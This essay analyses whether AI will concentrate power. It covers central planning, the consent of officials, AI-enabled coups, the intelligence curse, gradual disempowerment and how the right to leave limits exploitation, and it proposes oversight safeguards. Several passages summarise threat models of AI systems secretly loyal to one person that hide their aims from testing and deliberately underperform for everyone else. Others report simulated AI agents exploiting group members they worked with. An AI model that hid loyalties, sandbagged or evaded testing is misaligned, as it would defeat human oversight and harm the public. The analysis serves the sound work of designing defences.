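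Who uses AI may matter more than how many layers remain. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis analyzed surveys of more than 30,000 American employees up to early 2026. By then, just over 40 percent of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with just over 20 percent of employees who managed nobody. If that gap lasts, AI may strengthen headquarters first, even in firms where everyone can use it.

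### Which limits on a center will last

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that several forces could keep decisions local. One is that people may handle rare cases better than AI, which learns most from what happens often. Their examples from 2025, such as folding laundry and learning from a few pictures, are a poor basis for institutions that should last for decades, since AI has improved quickly and will probably keep improving. A center may even have an advantage with rare cases, because something that happens once in ten years at each café happens about a hundred times a year across a chain of a thousand. Local people keep their advantage mainly in cases that are peculiar to one place and unrecorded.

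Much of what firms know is still hard for a center to use. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (2026) describes it as scattered across software systems, paper documents and the heads of experienced staff. People can also refuse to share it. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment with 2,000 American and British managers, in which those who watched a video about AI displacing workers became much less willing to adopt AI. These obstacles can slow a center, but a determined owner can digitize the documents and replace the managers.

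The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the shortage of data is more fundamental. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), his main example is a contest in which 160 teams used years of data to predict what would happen to particular families, and did only slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that nobody can predict an individual's life. But a water planner needs to forecast the demand of a whole village, which is easier. A central planner also only has to know more than the local people it replaces, and the village council can't predict those families' lives either.

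Signals can't travel faster than light, so delay will always limit central control. A rover on Mars has to avoid a rock without waiting for instructions from Earth. But on a river, where water takes hours to reach the next village, a signal delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference. Even where delay makes local action necessary, it doesn't protect anyone's right to choose the goal. The Mars rover still carries out a mission that people on Earth chose.

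Contracts will also remain incomplete however capable AI becomes, because nobody can list every event in advance. Someone near an unforeseen event will need authority to act, but that could be an AI agent that headquarters owns and can replace at any time. Using such agents would spread out decisions without creating another center of power.

Some decisions may still need a person. In Farach's model, AI reduces the time a manager spends on routine supervision but not the time she spends on decisions that can't easily be tested first. Suppose each worker takes up 4 hours of her 40-hour week, so she can supervise ten people. If AI takes over everything except 48 minutes of such decisions per worker, she can supervise at most fifty. A company can remove this limit by letting AI make those decisions too. Farach also assumed the remaining time instead of measuring it.

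Legal limits, unlike the others, don't depend on AI being bad at something. Competition rules can block mergers, privacy rules can prevent a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat such rules as a matter of politics more than economics. That makes them the most useful limits for someone designing institutions, though a center with enough political influence could have them repealed.

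### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu responded to hopes for AI planning. He pointed out that Stalin had enough information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible. Better knowledge would not have helped the victims, because their suffering did not come from a miscalculation. Acemoglu also stressed that Hayek was concerned with creating information as well as using it, which matters because a central planner can't collect what nobody knows yet.

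Chalmers develops this argument with the Walkman. Sony's surveys in the 1970s found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman in 1979 over his colleagues' objections. The surveys could not have recorded the demand, partly because people came to want a Walkman only after it existed. Preferences that form through choice are a problem for any planner who tries to measure what people want before deciding what to offer.

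But Morita also overruled the people around him, so his example shows the value of having many firms, each free to make a bet that others think foolish, rather than the value of decentralization inside a firm. A central planner could also run experiments, and AI would make them cheaper, but the planner would be less likely to approve an experiment that it expected to fail. It could also learn about people's tastes only from the choices it allowed them to make.

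Early evidence suggests that more computation does not easily replace trying things out. Farach cites a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues in which AI models chose between ways of continuing a piece of work. The models were right 62 percent of the time when the deciding evidence had already appeared, but only 21 percent when finding it required a lot of further work. Letting two of the models reason for longer made little difference overall. The scores will probably rise, and Farach doesn't report how well people would do, but the gap is what one would expect if some knowledge comes only from acting.

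In the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey argues that central direction works well for standardized work but poorly when technology is uncertain. Japan's closely coordinated companies refined existing processes so well that by 1980 its autoworkers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. But that coordination became a handicap when innovation shifted to software.

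Local knowledge also survives only if people keep learning. The café manager studied her neighborhood because the knowledge was profitable. If headquarters copies what she knows and makes the decisions itself, she has less reason to notice when tastes change. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, by neosimbionte, describes a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which AI improves decisions at first but slowly erodes the knowledge that people share. A center might make up for this loss with its own sensors and trials, but if it can't, it will be planning with increasingly outdated information.

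These replies are stronger against full central planning than against a partial move toward it. A commenter on Chalmers's essay at the Cosmos Institute made this objection, and it seems right. A government could leave new products to independent firms and still take over water, electricity and transport, where goals change slowly and sensors can measure most of what matters.

### AI for the people on the spot

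In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider only one direction in which knowledge can move. He points out that a franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge too, about marketing and supply chains, and that the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it.

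In the model, this raises *a*, the share of value a manager can achieve alone. If AI raised *a* from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for λ with two managers would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. With a hundred managers and a headquarters that can handle all of them, it would rise from 1.2 to 1.6. So AI can make both kinds of ownership more productive, and the balance between them depends on whether it helps headquarters or the managers more.

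Hitzig and Brynjolfsson answer "maybe", and add that single AI agents often outperform complicated teams of agents. This reply is weak because those comparisons concern how to organize AI for one task with one goal, whereas restaurant owners have their own goals and money. *Manager-AI Agency Dyads in Skilled Crafts* (Schatz and Blaschke, 2026), a study of 16 small German craft firms, provides some evidence for Goldfarb's view. The firms' managers used AI to carry out tasks, test their own reasoning and communicate with more people than they otherwise could. However, the firms had no headquarters to compete with, so the study can't show whether local managers or headquarters gain more from AI.

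Acemoglu worried that a few large companies would supply the AI that everyone uses, so he favored regulation to keep information decentralized. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely if several developers compete and the law permits open models. Either way, cheap AI doesn't guarantee local people independence, because a café owner who relies on a supplier's forecasts can lose access to them.

### Dividing the decisions on a river

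When villages share a river, sensors can measure its flow and the moisture in the fields, and one office can combine the readings into a forecast for everyone. A village loses little by giving up its own guess about next week's flow, provided it can check the forecast against the water that arrives.

Farmers should continue to choose their own crops. A farmer may not know whether she wants to grow vegetables until she has tried, and she bears the loss if they fail. She also has a reason to exaggerate her need for water if the office will cut her share when she reports a surplus. Letting farmers trade part of their water would reveal more about what they need than asking them would.

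Control of the sluice gates is a harder case, since coordination matters a lot and AI may do it well. The villages could test this by drawing lots to choose which groups of villages would have their gates set by the office for a few seasons. The other groups would receive the same forecasts but set their own gates. Comparing the harvests and the water that reached the last fields would show how much the villages gained from central control rather than from better information. The villages that kept control of their gates would also still know how to run them if the forecasts failed.

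## Checking whether people could still refuse a center that has AI

If the river office takes over the sluice gates, the villages may still have some protection, because the person who closes each gate can refuse to cut off a village that voted against the office. If motors and software close the gates, the office no longer needs anyone's agreement. Farmers at the tail end of Nepal's canals lost influence in the same way when concrete headworks made their labor unnecessary.

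Centers have had to share power partly because they lacked local knowledge and partly because they needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who could refuse to carry out their orders. AI could end this dependence on people even where local knowledge still matters.

### Why it matters how many people must agree

Suppose a minister needs fifty officials to carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing and telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is 92 percent. If the minister needs only five officials, it falls to 23 percent. The same arithmetic makes a hundred laboratories more dangerous than one, but here the public is safer when more people are involved.

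If fifty copies of one AI system did the officials' work, they would probably all obey or all refuse, because they have the same training. Using more copies therefore wouldn't make a refusal more likely.

Real officials offer less protection than these figures suggest, because they don't decide independently. Fear can make nearly all of them comply, as it did with many officials during China's famine. Officials can also obstruct good policies, as some did with community forestry in Nepal. Still, needing many people's cooperation makes it harder to do something most of them would find shocking.

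### What each group can withhold

Soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. They can also overthrow a government or stand by while others do, so it can't treat them, or the people they come from, too badly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that autonomous weapons would weaken both checks, and that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow. A ruler might not need to automate the whole army. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because the rest of the army did not intervene.

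Officials can delay an order, interpret it narrowly or leak it. Their limited number also protects people, because governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. Forethought warns that cheap AI labor would let a leader use those powers fully, perhaps only against opponents.

Workers can strike or quit. *Extreme power concentration*, by Hadshar for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale now has to persuade a great many people that it is at least acceptable, but with enough AI, a small group could act without persuading them.

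Taxpayers have a slower kind of influence. A state funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also depends on most of them paying without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens' labor, taxes and military service.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

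Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

The first is open loyalty to one leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. If nobody settles what the robots should do when his orders break the law, they might follow him in a coup.

The second is a secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The head of an AI company could have its AI systems build a new generation that secretly serves him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. The army might eventually buy systems that are secretly loyal to him.

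The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A few executives or officials could use it to hack the army's robots and turn them against the government. They could also design and build their own weapons in secret, without workers who might report them. A president could use it to win elections, find legal loopholes and remove the limits on his power one by one.

These dangers can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI researchers obey only him can more easily make AI systems secretly loyal to him, and those systems can do their best work for him while deliberately doing worse work for everyone else.

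The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking. An AI's loyalties, whether open or secret, also become dangerous only if armies and governments put AI in charge of important work. The argument applies even without an existing dictatorship or a single AI developer, though having only one developer would increase the danger.

Each route has a different weak step. Open loyalty depends on an army replacing soldiers with machines without limiting who can command them. When Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, she objected that armies usually buy new technology slowly. Hadshar answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, and that an army used to moving slowly might be badly prepared to check AI systems if a crisis made it hurry. That is plausible, but it means the danger depends on a crisis as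 well as the technology.

A secret loyalty in an AI has to stay hidden through repeated testing. When Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, researchers could already train AI to hide its aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection would be harder if only the developer had AI good enough to do the testing.

Exclusive access depends on a large and lasting lead, and on turning intelligence into power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation that casts doubt on the second condition. If intelligence means being able to achieve one's goals in many areas, the most intelligent people alive would be leaders such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, but most people who worry about superhuman AI mean something else by intelligence. This is a fair objection to the idea that a brilliant AI adviser could easily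 put someone in control of a country. It doesn't apply to open loyalty, because robot soldiers don't need to be brilliant to obey.

### When a government doesn't need its taxpayers

Suppose a year of school costs the state $10,000 per child and later brings in $15,000 in extra taxes. Even a selfish government would pay for it. If AI does most jobs and the extra taxes fall to $1,000, the state loses $9,000 per child. It will then keep funding school only if voters insist, it fears unrest, or its leaders care.

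Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI would do this to schools, roads, welfare and much else. They compare it to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to make its people productive. They think a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have even less, because extracting oil takes some workers and the oil eventually runs out.

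The argument has three premises. The first is that governments and companies invest in people mainly because people bring in money or can threaten their power. The second is that AI will produce most of what people now produce. The third is that people who have lost their economic value will be unable to protect themselves in other ways.

The third premise is the weakest. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s on. From 1971 to 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that such differences arise because the threat of revolt pushed some rulers to spend on welfare. Drago and Laine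 reply that a ruler can take back what he gave under threat, and that AI surveillance and drones could remove the threat. But then people are harmed by losing the ability to rebel as well as by losing their economic value.

Votes also give people influence. Retired people can't strike, yet democracies look after them. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and has remained one of the world's best-governed countries, probably because it was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

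Hadshar warned in her 80,000 Hours interview that Norway may also have escaped because its share, 30 percent, is fairly low. She put the share at about 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea, and she expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. Norway's example is encouraging, but nobody can test yet whether a country could escape at that level.

Drago and Laine offer a way to watch for the problem by tracking how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. Taxes on all companies made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If AI companies alone begin to supply a share like that of oil in Norway or Saudi Arabia, where it is 75 percent, the government will no longer have much financial reason to listen to citizens. A country that wants stronger institutions should build them before then.

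### Losing influence without a plot

In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, nobody has to seize power, and the AI systems don't have to rebel.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. They do so partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people.
2. AI gradually replaces people because it is cheaper or better, and organizations that hold out lose to those that don't.
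3. As institutions need people less, they drift away from what people want. Where they already reward something harmful, AI pursues it more effectively.
4. Trouble spreads. Companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which earns them still more.
5. In the end people can't change the outcome, possibly not even to secure food and shelter.

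If workers lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then have money, but the state would have power over them that it didn't have when they earned their own living. Hadshar makes a similar point, that people who live on state payments can't strike because they have no work to withhold.

The second step is persuasive within an industry but less so between countries, because a country can fall somewhat behind its rivals and still survive. The fourth and fifth steps are weaker. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between institutions don't inherently favor human interests, citing tobacco companies, which spent decades influencing governments and the public. But governments later restricted tobacco, so people can also use the same links to correct a harm. The correction was slow and came from voters, doctors and courts who still had influence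 of their own.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A country where most people have lost their livelihoods may be too unstable to keep building data centers.

There is little direct evidence either way. Kulveit and colleagues admit that it is hard to judge how much protection people get from being needed by institutions, because nobody has seen institutions that don't need people. They propose tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Those figures would at least show whether the second step is happening.

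### Elections that matter less and less

Hadshar expects a messier path, in which attempts to seize power, extreme wealth and public confusion reinforce one another. In the future she described to 80,000 Hours, Americans still vote, but the parties choose their candidates using large technology companies' AI systems, which are biased toward people those companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete over who will give voters the most. Voters are getting richer and don't object. Meanwhile, a few very wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes.

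Qureshi's best objection was that almost nobody wants power to become more concentrated, including most of the people who are powerful now, who would lose too. Hadshar gave two reasons why opponents might fail to stop it. Change could come too fast for courts and parliaments, which developed to work at human speed. People might also not understand what was happening, especially if they got their news through AI systems that the powerful controlled. She also noted that AI companies and governments are already racing for dominance, though doing so may not be in their interest.

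Her account is more believable than a sudden coup in one respect, because no single step has to look like an outrage. That also makes it hard to say what would prove her account wrong. *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post about her article, leaves open whether it is better to intervene early, when checks are eroding, or late, when someone is visibly grabbing power. Acting early seems better for anyone designing an institution. A legislature can easily refuse to let a minister command a new system alone, but it would have to fight him to take that power back later.

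### Why power might stay spread out

Several companies compete to build the most capable AI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If courts, newspapers and opposition parties have nearly the same AI as the government, exclusive access to the best model gives the government much less of an advantage.

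Forethought agrees that wide access would help people keep one another in check. But it expects rising costs to reduce the number of developers, and companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. That delay could matter a lot if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon, partly because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote in one of their tests. But AI has improved so quickly that this limit may not last long.

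Competition also does little to prevent open loyalty. A police chief who wants an obedient system can buy one from any company willing to sell it, or retrain an open-weight model.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organizations change more slowly than technology. AI may find a new drug quickly, for example, but the clinical trials still take years. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Both technologies spread through institutions that people could reform along the way. Slow change gives a government time to add new checks as automation removes old ones. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will add them, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves think that institutions need serious reform.

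AI could even be better than people at refusing. If a developer trains a system to reject illegal orders and the training works, every copy will reject them, while a ministry can't count on every official to do so. The difficulty is deciding what the system should do when a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal.

AI can also help citizens and courts watch the powerful. Hadshar thinks it will make finding the truth much easier, though she expects governments and large companies to keep an advantage because they have more data and better systems. That advantage may matter less than she fears. To find out whether the police stop one group more often than another, a court needs the records of the stops and a reasonably good AI system to read them, but that system doesn't have to be better than the one the police have.

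These are good reasons to doubt that a few people will soon control a whole country. They are weaker for a single ministry or police force, which can automate its work in a few years and put one person in command without anyone planning a coup.

### Four questions for a tax office

An institution's overseers can check whether people could still refuse it by asking which tasks still need many people's consent, which tasks AI now does, who can command that AI, and who would notice if it were misused.

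Imagine a tax office that can legally audit any of a million businesses but used to have staff for only 10,000 audits a year. It now has an AI system that checks every business. The minister wants to punish 500 businesses that gave money to the opposition.

| Task | People who once had to cooperate | How it works now | Who can command it | Who would notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to audit | 20 planners | AI checks everyone | Nobody needs to choose | Nobody needs to |
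| Examining the accounts | 400 auditors | AI, with 30 people checking samples | The head of audits | The 30 checkers, if they see the right cases |
| Deciding whom to fine | 50 case officers | AI decides and one officer signs | Whoever can change the criteria for fines | Almost nobody |
| Hearing appeals | 12 judges | 12 judges | Nobody outside the court | The judges, but only one case at a time |

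Auditing every business prevents the minister from singling out some for an audit, but the minister could still single them out for fines. Suppose 30 percent of businesses make small mistakes, and the office normally fines one in ten of those and sends the rest a warning. It would fine about 30,000 businesses, including 15 of the opposition's donors. If the minister had someone change the criteria so that the office fined nine in ten of the donors who made mistakes, it would fine 135 of them. The total would rise by only 120, or 0.4 percent, and each fine would be for a real mistake.

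The officer's signature gives little protection. If she signs 240 fines in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each, and no single file shows that the business is a donor. A judge who hears one appeal has the same problem. But a parliamentary auditor who can compare all the fines with the public list of donors would find the pattern in an afternoon.

The office should therefore focus its safeguards on the criteria for fines. Changing the criteria could require approval from a second official whom the minister can't dismiss. Parliament's auditor should be able to read every version of the criteria, and every fine and warning, without the minister's permission. The office could also send the largest fines for review to officers who have enough time to read the file and the right to say no.

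A police force still needs officers to make arrests, but the number who must agree depends on the task. Stopping a march of 5,000 people takes a large force, and many of the officers may have friends in the crowd. Arresting the ten organizers the night before might take only forty officers, whom a chief could choose for their loyalty. Finding the organizers used to be the hard part, because it took a roomful of detectives who might ask why they were looking. If an AI system can search phone records and camera footage, the chief no longer needs those detectives. Far fewer people then have to agree, even if every patrol officer still has a job.

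The police force's automated searches are therefore the part to watch. Every search for a named person could require a case number and a reason, and go into a record the chief can't alter. A judge should regularly read a random sample of these searches, as well as every search for a journalist, candidate or protest organizer.

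## Keeping the threat of exit effective

A business can change accountants, though not tax offices. An accountant who knows a client can leave has a reason to do honest work even if nobody inspects it. Exit can therefore still protect people after a center has replaced the employees who might have refused its orders. The strength of that protection depends on how quickly people can leave and how much the center loses when they do.

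### Choosing a town like a shop

Governments find it hard to learn how much people want services such as parks and schools, because anyone who expects others to pay has a reason to understate what they want. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal these wishes by choosing where to live. A family with children may pick a town that spends a lot on schools, while a golfer may pick one with a municipal course. He assumed that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. He also assumed that one town's services don't affect other towns, and that each town has an ideal size and tries to reach it.

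Moving costs money. If lifeguards everywhere win higher wages, taxes rise in every town with a beach, and residents who don't care about beaches have to decide whether lower taxes elsewhere are worth the cost of moving. If moving is too expensive, they stay and keep paying for lifeguards they don't want.

In Tiebout's model, each town offers a fixed mix of taxes and services, and residents sort themselves among the towns. The towns don't improve when people leave. He comes closest to the idea of discipline in a footnote, where he observes that a city manager whose costs exceed those of similar towns will lose his job. Those costs are public, so voters can easily compare them.

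The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is mainly about how members can discipline an organization that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight if the person complaining could leave. But the people who care most about quality may leave first, and then the organization loses its best critics.

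Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a damaging step that leaders can prevent by changing their policy. Members with a voice in that policy get a share of the benefit everyone gains when nobody leaves. A very effective threat of exit may therefore produce hardly any departures, so counting departures is a poor way to measure how effective the threat is.

The threat of exit can work even if only some members are ready to leave. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority of well-informed people who shop around can keep local governments competitive for everyone. This works because a town can't repair the streets only for residents who might move. An AI service that sets separate terms for each customer could predict who is likely to leave and save its best terms for them, so the informed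 minority would no longer protect other customers.

### Why a large center can ignore one departure

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) shows how a center's size can weaken the threat of exit. In its model, a group consists of a center and the members who let it decide for them. Everyone in the group shares equally in a fixed cost of 1 per round, and each member also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control. The center can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from her every round. Members can leave only when a five-round lock-in ends, and the game has a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round.

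A person on her own pays the whole cost of 1. In a group of *m* people she pays 1/*m* and loses 0.6, so joining is worthwhile if 1/*m* + 0.6 is at most 1. That requires *m* to be at least 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile group has three people.

The largest group in which the threat of exit can restrain the center depends on how much the center loses when one member leaves. The remaining *m* − 1 people, including the center, split the leaver's 1/*m* share of the cost, so the center's own share rises by only 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round. That is 0.167 in a group of three, 0.024 in a group of seven and 0.001 in a group of thirty. Members join for the average saving, which keeps growing with the size of the group, but the center values each member only for the marginal saving she brings.

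The center gains an expected 1.96 from exploiting one member for five rounds, allowing for the chance that the game ends early. Let *r* be the chance that she detects the exploitation and leaves. If she leaves for good, the center pays its higher bill in every later round. It can expect 95.1 such rounds, so its expected loss in a group of *m* is 95.1 × *r*/(*m*(*m* − 1)). If *r* is 1, the loss is 2.26 in a group of seven, which exceeds the gain and deters the center, but in a group of eight it is 1.70, which is less than the gain.

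For any shared cost *c*, gain from exploitation *g*, chance of continuing *p* and lock-in of *L* rounds, exit deters exploitation if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *r* × *c* × *p*ᴸ / (*g* × (1 − *p*ᴸ)).

With the values above, the right side is 48.5, so the largest group that fits has seven members (7 × 6 = 42, but 8 × 7 = 56). Groups of three to seven are both worth joining and small enough for exit to work. Thirty people could form five to ten such groups. A single group of thirty would take fewer resources to run, but its center would lose only 0.11 when a victim left.

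The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Group sizes that qualify | Centers needed for 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 7 | 5 to 10 |
| *r* falls to 0.5 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| *r* falls to 0.25 | 3 to 4 | 8 to 10 |
| Lock-in falls to 1 round | 3 to 16 | 2 to 10 |
| Lock-in rises to 20 rounds | 3 | 10 |
| Lock-in rises to 50 rounds | None | Impossible |
| Gain from exploitation falls to 0.2 | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
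| Loss of control rises to 0.8 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 6 |

With a lock-in of 50 rounds, the threat of exit can discipline only a group of two, but a group needs at least three people to be worth joining, so no group size meets both conditions.

A victim may also have little reason to leave a large group. In a group of thirty, she contributes 0.03 and loses 0.6 in control and 0.4 to the center, for a total of 1.03. On her own, she would contribute 1. If leaving is any trouble, she will probably stay, so *r* may be lowest where the center has least to fear from a departure.

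The limit of seven isn't a guide to the right size for a real organization, because it grows roughly with the square root of the shared cost. To raise it from 7 to 70, the shared cost would have to be about a hundred times as large relative to the gain from exploiting one member.

The effect of size also depends on how the center benefits from its members. A company that earns a profit on each customer loses that profit when the customer leaves, however many others it has. With the same values as before, a certain and permanent departure would deter the company at any size, provided each customer brought in at least 0.021 per round. With a lock-in of 50 rounds, that minimum rises to 0.26. Size therefore matters most in a cooperative or a joint county service, whose members share costs, while a long lock-in weakens exit in companies too.

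### What AI agents did with the power to exploit

The model shows which groups could work, but not that anyone would form them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested this by running ten simulations, each with 30 AI agents based on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. The agents all started in one group in five simulations and on their own in the other five. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds. Victims always noticed exploitation and had to leave at the end of the period, so *r* was 1. Between periods, agents could also leave voluntarily, join another center or offer to become one.

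In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven members, which the researchers counted as polycentric. All ten simulations reached this state, but none stayed in it. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, then lost members and formed again. The measure is loose, since agents spent only about 27 percent of their time in groups of three to seven.

After the first period, centers exploited members 53 percent of the time in simulations where agents started in one group and 42 percent of the time where they started on their own. Sharing costs produced a surplus in both cases, but the centers took 104 percent of it in the first and 92 percent in the second. A share above 100 percent means that the other members would have been better off alone.

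The researchers then gave GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, the same 1,988 decisions about whether to exploit that Luna had faced. Sol began new exploitation in 42 percent of them and Luna in 32 percent, so two models can behave differently in the same position. Both began exploitation more often in groups above the limit of seven, as the theory predicts. But within the limit, where exploitation shouldn't be worthwhile according to the theory, Luna still began it in 21 percent of cases and Sol in 31 percent.

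The experiment shows that a right to leave, even with perfect detection, may protect people very little from a center that pursues only its own gain. These rates aren't evidence that either model tends to cheat the people it works for, because the instructions told each agent to maximize its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment". Sol also judged only situations that Luna had created, so nobody knows what a society of Sol agents would have looked like.

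### Replaceable members

The most likely reason is that the theory assumes nobody takes the victim's place. In the simulations, other agents could join the center as soon as she left, and she might later be able to return. In the 440 cases where Sol exploited and Luna did not, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher costs that would follow a departure, while Sol's were mostly about members who would stay or arrive. A model's explanation may not reveal what caused its choice, but Sol's reasoning is consistent with the arithmetic.

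If a newcomer fills the place at once, the center keeps the 1.96 it took and loses nothing. In a group of seven, the place would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds before the center lost as much as it had gained. That is twice the length of a simulation. Even in a group of three, it would have to stay empty for 14 rounds.

Newcomers kept arriving partly because they couldn't know what they were joining. Each agent saw only how its own center had treated it, and victims had no way to warn others. A public record of how centers treat their members would make it harder for a center that mistreats them to replace those who leave, which could matter as much as making it easier to leave.

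### Designing for exit

The chance *r* equals the chance that a member notices exploitation multiplied by the chance that she leaves once she has noticed. If each is 50 percent, *r* is only 25 percent.

Audits help people notice when an AI agent works against their interests. Someone whose agent books her flights can't tell whether it favors airlines that pay its developer, but an auditor who compares thousands of bookings can. Easy monitoring may also let people form larger groups safely, as Chilean fishers did in an experiment that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite. An auditor who can impose fines can deter misconduct without relying on exit, but if she catches one case in four, the fine has to be more than four times the gain from the misconduct.

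Data portability helps people leave a service by letting them take their data in a form that another service can use. For an AI agent, that data should include the user's standing instructions and what the agent has learned about her preferences. Interoperability lets rival services work together, so a shop could change its ordering agent and still deal with suppliers that keep theirs.

Both measures make it easier to join a center as well as to leave one, so a center that exploits its members could more quickly replace those who leave. Portability rules should therefore come with a duty to publish how many customers left, what they complained about and what an audit found.

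Short contracts reduce the lock-in, but a supplier may want a long one to recover the cost of adapting its system to a customer. The customer can pay for that work separately at the start and keep the right to leave each month. The threat of exit also weakens when the center has a short time horizon. If the chance of continuing falls from 99 to 90 percent, the largest group that exit can discipline falls from seven to two. A founder about to sell her company, or a minister about to retire, has little reason to worry about next year's departures. Customers could hold back part of the payment until after their next chance to leave.

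Public bodies also lock in their members. If counties vote every five years on whether to renew a river authority's powers, each county is locked in until the next vote. Counties could leave sooner if the authority only maintains their sewage plants, since they can hire someone else to do that. But a county shouldn't be able to leave to avoid a charge for polluting its neighbors, because then the worst polluters would leave first. The right to change suppliers should be much broader than the right to drop a rule about spillovers.

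Members can also deter a large center from exploiting them by leaving together if it does. In the group of thirty, twelve members would have to leave for good to make exploiting one member unprofitable. If all 29 left, the center would lose about 92, more than the 57 it could gain by exploiting them all. Thirty towns that use the same AI system could agree in advance to switch suppliers together if an independent auditor finds that the supplier has cheated any of them. They would need a second supplier that can take them all, and someone who doesn't work for the first supplier to organize the move.

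Merger control keeps groups small enough for the threat of exit to work, and preserves other groups for members to join. Suppose thirty people form six groups of five, and two groups merge. Each member's fee, which is their share of the cost, falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the members may well vote for the merger. But the new group has ten people, and its center can now profit by taking 0.4 from any of them. A competition authority that looked only at the fee would approve the merger. It should also ask how many comparable services would remain, and how long a customer would need to move to one.

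Other measures reduce what can be gained from exploitation or what members give up by joining. An AI agent that can read a firm's accounts but not pay its bills can take less from the firm. If members keep some decisions for themselves, they lose less control by joining, so smaller groups become worthwhile and people have more centers to choose from.

If cheaper AI cut the shared cost from 1 to 0.75, the workable range would shrink to groups of five or six, because each member would save the center less. At 0.5, nobody would gain by joining a group, because the saving could never make up for the loss of control, but people also wouldn't need to discipline a center they could do without.

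### The EU Data Act

The European Union has turned several of these ideas into law for cloud services, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. Its Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a provider must let customers move their data to a rival or to their own machines, and can't require more than two months' notice. RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* (2025) adds that fixed-term contracts remain lawful, but any fee for ending one early must be proportionate.

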